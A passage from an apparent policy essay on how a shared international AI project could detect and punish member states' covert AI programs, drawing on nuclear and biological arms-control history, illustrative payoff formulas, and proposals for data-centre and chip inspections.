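Besides its nuclear material, a state that signs must report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges and similar equipment, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, and the other buildings on the same site as a nuclear plant. That last requirement closes the gap that Iraq had used at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples, which may hold traces of uranium or plutonium, anywhere else in the country, and to look further if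 the samples leave questions open. If the state says it can't provide such access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had built a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. The one known case of a state pursuing a weapons program under the protocol is Iran, which denies having done so. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared places there. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Signing is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline, and the record may reflect which states sign as much as how well the inspections work. A shared AI project could remove that choice by making wide access a condition of membership.

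The protocol also depends on outside information. Governments had tipped off the IAEA about at least some of the three Iranian sites. In MIT News' *Explained*, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp says the most powerful insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. He also notes that inspectors used their extra rights in Iran to make at least 60 visits to places outside its declared program over about three years. Intelligence agencies can tell inspectors where to look, and the right of access lets inspectors check a suspicion and collect evidence that other governments will accept.

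Even so, inspectors are slow to reach certainty. The IAEA's report for 2021 covered 132 states that had both kinds of agreement, and for 60 of them it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear activities. An evaluation that takes more than a year is tolerable when a secret program needs a decade, but it would be too slow for a covert AI program that could succeed within months.

### A ban without inspectors

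The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapon, had no inspectors and required no declarations. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could similarly block any finding against itself in MacAskill's plan.

The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons program just as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for making medicines. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Moscow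 blamed contaminated meat, and without inspectors nobody could establish the cause.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, exposed the program when he defected to Britain during a visit to France in 1989. According to a Federation of American Scientists profile of Biopreparat, his account revealed a program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, supplied more detail in 1992. By then, about two decades after the ban was signed, the program was still running, and it continued in some form under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s.

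This case allows a rough check on the whistleblower rate assumed earlier, one decisive report per 1,000 person-years. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, and Pasechnik defected 17 years after the signing. If all of those experts understood the program throughout, the rate was one decisive report per 17,000 to 34,000 person-years.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year at the earlier invented rate | At one report per 17,000 person-years |
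|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 25% |

A single case can't establish the rate, and the program was probably smaller in its early years. The Soviet state also punished disloyalty severely and controlled foreign travel, which a democratic member of a shared project could not easily do. But some current or future members might resemble the Soviet Union more than Canada, and for them the earlier table is much too optimistic.

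Exposure had few consequences for the Soviet government. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow, at first mostly in private, when both wanted good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Biopreparat shrank mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed. More than half of its scientists left, many for better laboratories in the West.

Fear that the other side was cheating also seems to have played a part. The United States had halted its own program in 1969. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories. Without inspectors, the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped, and it may not have wanted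 to.

From 1949, the Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons, and it kept up such accusations for decades. All of them were fabrications, according to Leitenberg's testimony in U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A shared AI project would need a way to test accusations as well as make them, because a member that was cheating would have good reason to accuse others.

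### Designs taken from Urenco

Urenco is the closest precedent for a shared project that feeds a national one. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up this uranium enrichment enterprise under a 1970 treaty and worked together on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form so that the heavier atoms move outwards and the lighter ones can be drawn off.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for FDO, a laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner, UCN. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974, while working at UCN, and left Europe for Pakistan in 1975. The Dutch government investigated from 1975 to 1980 and concluded that Pakistan had obtained and copied one of UCN's machines. The wider extent of the theft became clear only in 2003 and 2004, when further evidence from investigations of enrichment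 programs in Iran and Libya indicated that Khan had taken designs for several Urenco machines.

Nuclear inspections did not help against Khan's theft, because inspectors track uranium and he took designs, not uranium. Only secrecy rules protected the designs. The Dutch investigation began in the year he left, which was quick compared with the Iraqi and Soviet cases but still too late to recover them.

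Pakistan faced penalties after the theft, but they were not enough to stop its weapons program. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment program, resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

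Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, so the partners had no share to withdraw from it. An outside state could likewise take knowledge from a shared AI project, and even a perfect sharing formula would not deter it. Members could do this more easily than Khan did, because their engineers would be in the project by right and their governments could ask them what they had learned when they came home.

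How much Khan's theft mattered is disputed. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that many developing countries could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, and that a secret program to do so is very hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programs and found that access to foreign technology had stopped being a constraint by the 1980s. On this view, the theft saved Pakistan time, but Pakistan could eventually have built centrifuges without it. For a shared AI project, the time that theft saves may matter more than whether a covert program could eventually succeed without it, because the program has to finish within the response window.

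The designs were also far from a finished weapon. Enrichment is measured in separative work units, and each machine could produce an estimated 2 to 5 a year. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, so Pakistan had to build about 1,000 to 2,500 machines and run them for a year.

### How long programs stayed hidden

No published study seems to have measured how long secret nuclear programs went undetected across all known cases, but figures for individual programs are easier to find. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the United States discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in the last months of 1960. By then, more than five years had passed since Israel secretly committed itself to the program, more than three since its secret bargain with France, and at least two since digging began.

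| Program | Start of the secret work | Discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | 1955 | Late 1960 | At least 5 years |
| Iraq's enrichment | About 1981 | 1991 | About 10 years |
| Soviet biological weapons under the ban | 1972 | 1989 | 17 years |

The average time to discovery is about 11 years, which corresponds to a 9% chance of discovery each year if the chance stayed constant. At that rate, the other members would have a 61% chance of finding a program within ten years. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, two equal members would need a response window of more than six years to deter each other.

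These three cases are not a fair sample. They are famous because they were discovered late, so the sample leaves out programs that other governments noticed early and stopped by quiet pressure, as the United States did with South Korea in the 1970s. That makes detection look slower than it was. The sample also leaves out any program that nobody ever found, which makes detection look faster. Intelligence agencies had few or no satellites when Israel began digging, and they have many now.

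The closest thing to a systematic study measures accuracy rather than delay. Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programs by American, British, and West and East German intelligence. He reports in Good Authority that the British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German estimates were wrong about half the time. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. The American exaggeration of Iraq's weapons programs in 2003 was a major exception.

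A record of 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a judgement that a country has no weapons program counts as correct if the program never comes to light. Many estimates may also have been easy ones about countries with no interest in a bomb. And an agency can know that a program exists but badly misjudge its progress, which would matter a great deal to members deciding whether they still had time to respond.

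Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants from 1939 to 2012, gives the dates when they were built and operated, and marks those that states may have built in secret. Adding the date when outsiders first noticed each secret plant would allow a proper study of how long detection took, though the study would still miss plants that nobody has discovered.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs are missing from such records. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about the weapons, and new leaders often reveal their predecessors' secrets. The second reason would also apply to AI, but the first is weaker there because a state could use a secret AI lead in research, trade or cyber operations without announcing it.

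### What carries over to AI

Kemp explains that making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes many people and a long time, whereas a bomb could then be assembled in an office building or even a big kitchen. Nuclear inspectors therefore concentrate on the production of these materials. Training a frontier model is the stage of AI development most like that production, since it needs a large site, a lot of power and equipment that few companies make. Copying or adapting a finished model is more like assembling the bomb.

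Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The program of 100,000 chips that would pass MacAskill's limit in a year draws 14 times as much power. But if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, after three years about 3,700 chips, drawing around 5 megawatts, would be enough for a model of the same ability. Kemp describes a similar change in nuclear work. Reactors that make plutonium give off heat that infrared satellites can detect, while enrichment plants leave much fainter traces.

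Scarce inputs may be a stronger safeguard for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries have nuclear facilities, and Iraq built much of its own equipment for EMIS, an enrichment technique that the Americans had abandoned. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. A covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of a verification system to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

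Informants could also help expose a secret AI program, as they have past secret programs, but a leak doesn't always lead to discovery. Even the Manhattan Project, one of the most secret programs the United States had ever run, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014). Most Americans still learned of the bomb only when the United States used it. The shared AI project's verification body would need people who could recognise what a scrap of information meant and act on it.

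Joining a declared project may make cheating more visible. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected and makes sanctions more costly to the state. Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates were better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors checked only declared plants. But he also found that agencies were more likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy, and that their estimates got worse as programs grew larger and more complex. These findings are compatible because outsiders can notice that something is wrong without knowing how much. If a member had a huge legal AI industry, as the United States does, the others might suspect a covert program long before they could estimate its size.

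### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Speed is the most serious difference. Iraq needed more than a decade to approach a bomb, so even a ten-year delay in finding the program left time to stop it. Gan's follower needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has paused, and a member with a stolen copy of the best model might need less. If such a program took as long to discover as past ones did, it would almost always succeed before it was found.

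The speed of AI also undermines a hopeful lesson in Baker's history. All of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could strengthen quickly once they had the political will. Governments took six years, from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol, to correct the nuclear system's worst known mistake. They had that time because the mistake had not yet led to a bomb. An AI agreement might collapse after its first failure, before governments could correct it. Baker's advice would still be useful in that case, but governments would have to build and test the stronger system before they needed it.

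Know-how spreads from both nuclear and AI programs, but AI know-how can include the finished product. Pakistan had to turn Urenco's drawings into thousands of centrifuges and feed them with uranium. The weights of a trained model are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. Nuclear safeguards have nothing comparable to protect. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but a member that copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copying.

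Civilian and forbidden uses are also harder to tell apart for AI chips than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%, and an instrument can measure the difference. The same chip can serve customers and then train a forbidden model without changing in any way that an inspector could measure afterwards. Environmental samples helped to disprove Iraq's cover stories, and uranium particles revealed the three sites in Iran, but computing leaves no residue that would show what a data centre's chips were doing last year.

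Nuclear programs also tend to end in an event that others can observe. Baker notes that a worldwide sensor network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than a nuclear test. A covert AI program could reach its goal without any outward sign.

Incentives to comply may also differ between nuclear and AI agreements. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Daley therefore treats arms control as a source of methods for AI verification rather than a strategic model, but still thinks limited monitoring is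 plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expects its small lead to last has reason to refuse monitoring, while the state behind it would welcome the warning that monitoring provides.

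## Which penalties would be believed, and which inspections accepted?

The sharing threshold assumes that a member caught cheating loses its share and suffers a penalty. The American strategist Fred Iklé questioned that kind of assumption in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), published while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that a government deciding whether to cheat also considers how the other side will respond if it finds out. If the government expects to discourage, dodge or absorb that response, even excellent inspectors won't deter it.

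Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, listed four possible consequences of a detected breach. World opinion might turn against the cheat, or the injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly, and thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on bold ones. Restoring the balance wasn't enough either, and Iklé summed up the cheat's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

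Suppose the other members respond to a discovery only by shutting down the covert program. With the numbers used for the sharing threshold (a covert gain of 40, a program cost of 2 and an 80% chance of discovery), cheating brings a member 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6 more than honesty. The size of the member's share makes no difference, because the member keeps it even if caught. Inspectors would need a 95% chance of finding the program to remove this gain.

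Iklé concluded that the injured states must show they are ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous competition. A shared project has an easier option than the treaties of 1961 offered, because it can stop paying its members.

### Three penalties and their price

Taking away a member's share seems to be the penalty that would burden the other members least, but they would have to vote for it. MacAskill's plan for Forethought requires two thirds of the votes for enforcement. If votes matched the planned division of equity, the United States and seven of the eight other founders would together hold only about 65%, so they couldn't punish the remaining founder without support from countries outside the founding group.

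Evidence that satisfies an intelligence agency may not be enough to convince those countries. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts recounts that these "Yellow Rain" allegations failed to persuade many friendly governments, which came to distrust American evidence in general. He adds that governments can find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment.

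Cutting a member off from models, chips and AI trade would hurt it more, but even after a vote, each government would have to stop its own companies from selling, and those companies would bear much of the cost. Whether a government did so would depend on how much the breach threatened it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the non-proliferation treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A covert program close to the frontier might seem to threaten everyone, but a small one in a friendly country probably wouldn't. Sanctions sometimes work. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they played an important part in influencing North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, although North Korea went on to test a bomb in 2006.

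Any government that privately believes another is cheating can restart its own program without a vote or neutral proof, so a return to open racing is the fastest penalty and the hardest to block. It is also the penalty most likely to follow from a mistake, and it does the most harm to the punisher. *Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe that a race could bring, from a takeover by AI systems to a preventive war, and argues that even the likely winner would face them.

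Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence want governments to be willing to bomb illegal data centres. Katzke and Futerman reply that they expect the main deterrent to be fear of an arms race, which may be enough once leaders understand how dangerous one would be. But governments that threaten to resume racing would share that fear, which is why their threat can be empty in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

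The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues faces the same difficulty. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it. Its members would respond to a forbidden project with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

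### A member too important to expel

Suppose the largest member holds 52% of a project worth 100, and the others hold the remaining 48. If they expel it, they lose its data centres, chips and companies, and what remains is worth 30. They would therefore lose 18 by expelling it, so they will tolerate any covert program from which they expect to lose less. A member that knows this can cheat in steps, each too small to justify expulsion.

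The United States would be in this position under MacAskill's plan, even without its power to block the vote. So would the Netherlands and South Korea, despite their tiny shares, because the project would depend on their factories.

Iklé foresaw this reluctance. He thought an injured government might care more about its long-term policies than about a breach it could no longer undo. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper hostile to arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Roberts is much friendlier to arms control, but he too finds few cases in which other states brought a violator back into compliance, except where the regime changed, as in Russia.

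A smaller penalty might work better on such a member. Suppose the others shut down the covert program and fine the offender, but let it stay in the project. At an 80% chance of discovery, cheating brought an expected profit of 6, and a fine of 7.5 would cancel that, since 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. This fine is about a seventh of a 52% share, and the others could withhold it from the member's profits without losing any data centres. At a 50% chance of discovery, the fine would have to be 36. Either way, the offender would have to let the others close its program, and it might keep much of the knowledge it gained from the program.

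### Making punishment automatic

Members could also try to give up control of the decision. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could credibly promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. One is escrow, where the United States would give a third party something valuable and get it back only if it kept the promise.

A shared project could pay each member's share of the profits into an account abroad and release the money after, say, three years of clean inspections. The account holder would stop paying a member that cheated, so the other members would not have to agree to take anything from the offender.

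A state that plans to break its promise can wait until it has its deposit back. To prevent this, Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can keep using indefinitely, such as AI chips that it accesses remotely but houses in a country where it has little control. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. In MacAskill's plan, the half of the data centres outside the United States could serve this purpose, alongside the founders' kill switches.

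The deposit's size is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter may be too large for any legislature to approve, and one that looks large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Shares in the project would help here, since they should gain value as the technology does.

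A state with powerful AI might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so the attacker would have to strike the holder and that country at once. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today.

Somebody still has to decide that a breach has happened, and this matters even more for devices that act instantly. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie study could require chips to have an operating licence to run. Withholding licences could stop an offender's declared chips without help from customs officers. Aarne and Petrie warn, however, that one bloc might build in a flaw that let it restrict another bloc's chips. Members would then argue about who controls the shutoff, and a false alarm would stop chips before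 anyone could correct it. Freezing a member's profits while inspectors investigate would do less damage, since the project could repay an honest member in full.

### When punishment is doubtful

The sharing threshold can include this doubt. Let r be the probability that a finding leads to punishment. If the members find a covert program and do nothing, the offender keeps both its share and its covert gain, as if nobody had found it. The chance of punishment is then p × r, and pr replaces p in the formula:

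s ≥ [G(1 − pr)/(pr) + X − F − k/(pr)] / V.

With the earlier numbers and p = 0.8, a member needs a 12.5% share of the project if punishment is certain (r = 1). If r is 0.5, pr falls to 0.4 and the member needs 60%.

| Chance that a finding leads to punishment (r) | Share needed at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.5 | No share is enough | 60% | 41% |
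| 0.25 | No share is enough | No share is enough | No share is enough |

If members punish only half of the offenders that inspectors expose, finding every secret program deters no better than finding half of them and punishing every offender exposed. To deter secret programs among nine equal members, pr, the chance that a program is both found and punished, must be at least 82%. Even with perfect inspectors, each member would have to be at least 82% sure that the others would punish it for cheating.

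The formula may be too pessimistic, because members unwilling to expel an offender might still stop its program, or speed up their own work so that its lead is worth less. If discovery always removed half of the covert gain, even without punishment, the threshold at p = 0.8 and r = 0.5 would be 40% instead of 60%. If it removed all of the gain, the threshold would be 20%. Restoring the balance can't deter a cheat by itself, as Iklé saw, but it makes a doubtful punishment much more effective.

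A harsher penalty may not make up for doubtful punishment. Raising F lowers the threshold point for point as long as r stays the same, but r would probably fall. Suppose the others would impose a penalty of 5 after 90% of findings, but a penalty of 50, perhaps a trade embargo that hurt their own companies, after only 40%. At p = 0.8, the mild penalty gives a threshold of 18% and the harsh one gives 39%. The harsh penalty gives a lower threshold only if the others would impose it after at least about half of all findings.

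A harsh penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the project wrongly expels an honest member with a 41% share, the member loses 36 when F is 5 and 81 when F is 50. With a 5% chance of such a mistake, an honest member's expected loss rises from 1.8 to about 4.

Governments facing that risk would demand stronger proof, which would make inspectors miss more programs. In the earlier example of inspectors measuring a data centre's computing time, reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% also reduced detection from 59% to 20%. Under the looser standard, if punishment is certain and the penalty is 5, a member needs a 34% share to be deterred. Keeping that threshold under the stricter standard would require a penalty of more than 130, which is more than the whole project is worth.

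### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

When punishment is less certain, inspectors also need a better chance of finding a covert program. If two members each hold half of the project, the chance of detection (p) times the chance that punishment follows (r) must be at least 45% to deter them. The required chance of detection is therefore 45% if punishment is certain, 56% if r is 0.8, and about 75% if r is 0.6. Better detection usually requires more access to the host's territory, which an honest host may have good reasons to refuse.

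Coe and Vaynman (2019) model these reasons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can secretly arm and chooses whether to let the other monitor it. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but inspectors may also learn where a base is weak, how good the host's other weapons are, or whom to recruit as a spy. This knowledge would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

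Monitoring must therefore reveal enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. A member with a larger share needs less monitoring because it has more to lose.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The host would risk nothing by opening up further, so it could keep doing so until the other side was satisfied.

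Coe and Vaynman's main evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, who lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect its ruler, and that senior American officials mistook this for evidence of hidden weapons.

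Powerful democracies have refused inspections for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. It feared that its ally France would then stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany. The great powers did limit their large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory.

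Inspectors in a data centre might learn how to steal a model, what the host's armed forces were computing, or where a saboteur could cut the power. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. These dangers would probably be modest among the founders in MacAskill's plan, several of which already share intelligence, but much greater if China joined. The United States and China have not yet had to face the problem, because their new AI dialogue has no verification or enforcement mechanisms (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

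### Inspections that reveal less

Negotiators saved the missile ban in a second round of talks, when the United States reduced its demand to access to one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that this could miss some violations but judged it good enough, and they signed the treaty in 1987. Under this kind of arrangement, which arms controllers call *managed access*, the host lets inspectors check compliance with the treaty while keeping its other secrets hidden.

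*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar check for AI chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that run a finished text model need to send out very little. Inspectors could therefore limit each group of, for example, 128 chips to a connection too narrow for training with other groups but wide enough to answer customers' questions. They would need physical access to the chips but not to the host's code.

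Other methods let inspectors check the computing itself. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a separate centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. To test a model, the two sides could use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can be set to run only code both have approved. Neither side would see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

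The equipment itself can arouse suspicion, since its maker might have left a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors, one made by each rival bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. Both would still have to trust the casing around the mechanism that compares the outputs, so one bloc's casing might have to go inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the cost of these security measures, for example from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, would be tolerable.

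Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report breaches and keep everything else secret, which is difficult after the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a legal safeguard for searches of buildings, files and computers. Each warrant could require approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. This might stop inspectors from searching for unrelated secrets, but a cautious judge could also give a guilty host time to move its chips.

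Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of verification methods to need years of research, so a project that started soon would have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres in person. A wary state is more likely to refuse these visits than any other kind of inspection, so close allies might accept them long before rivals did.
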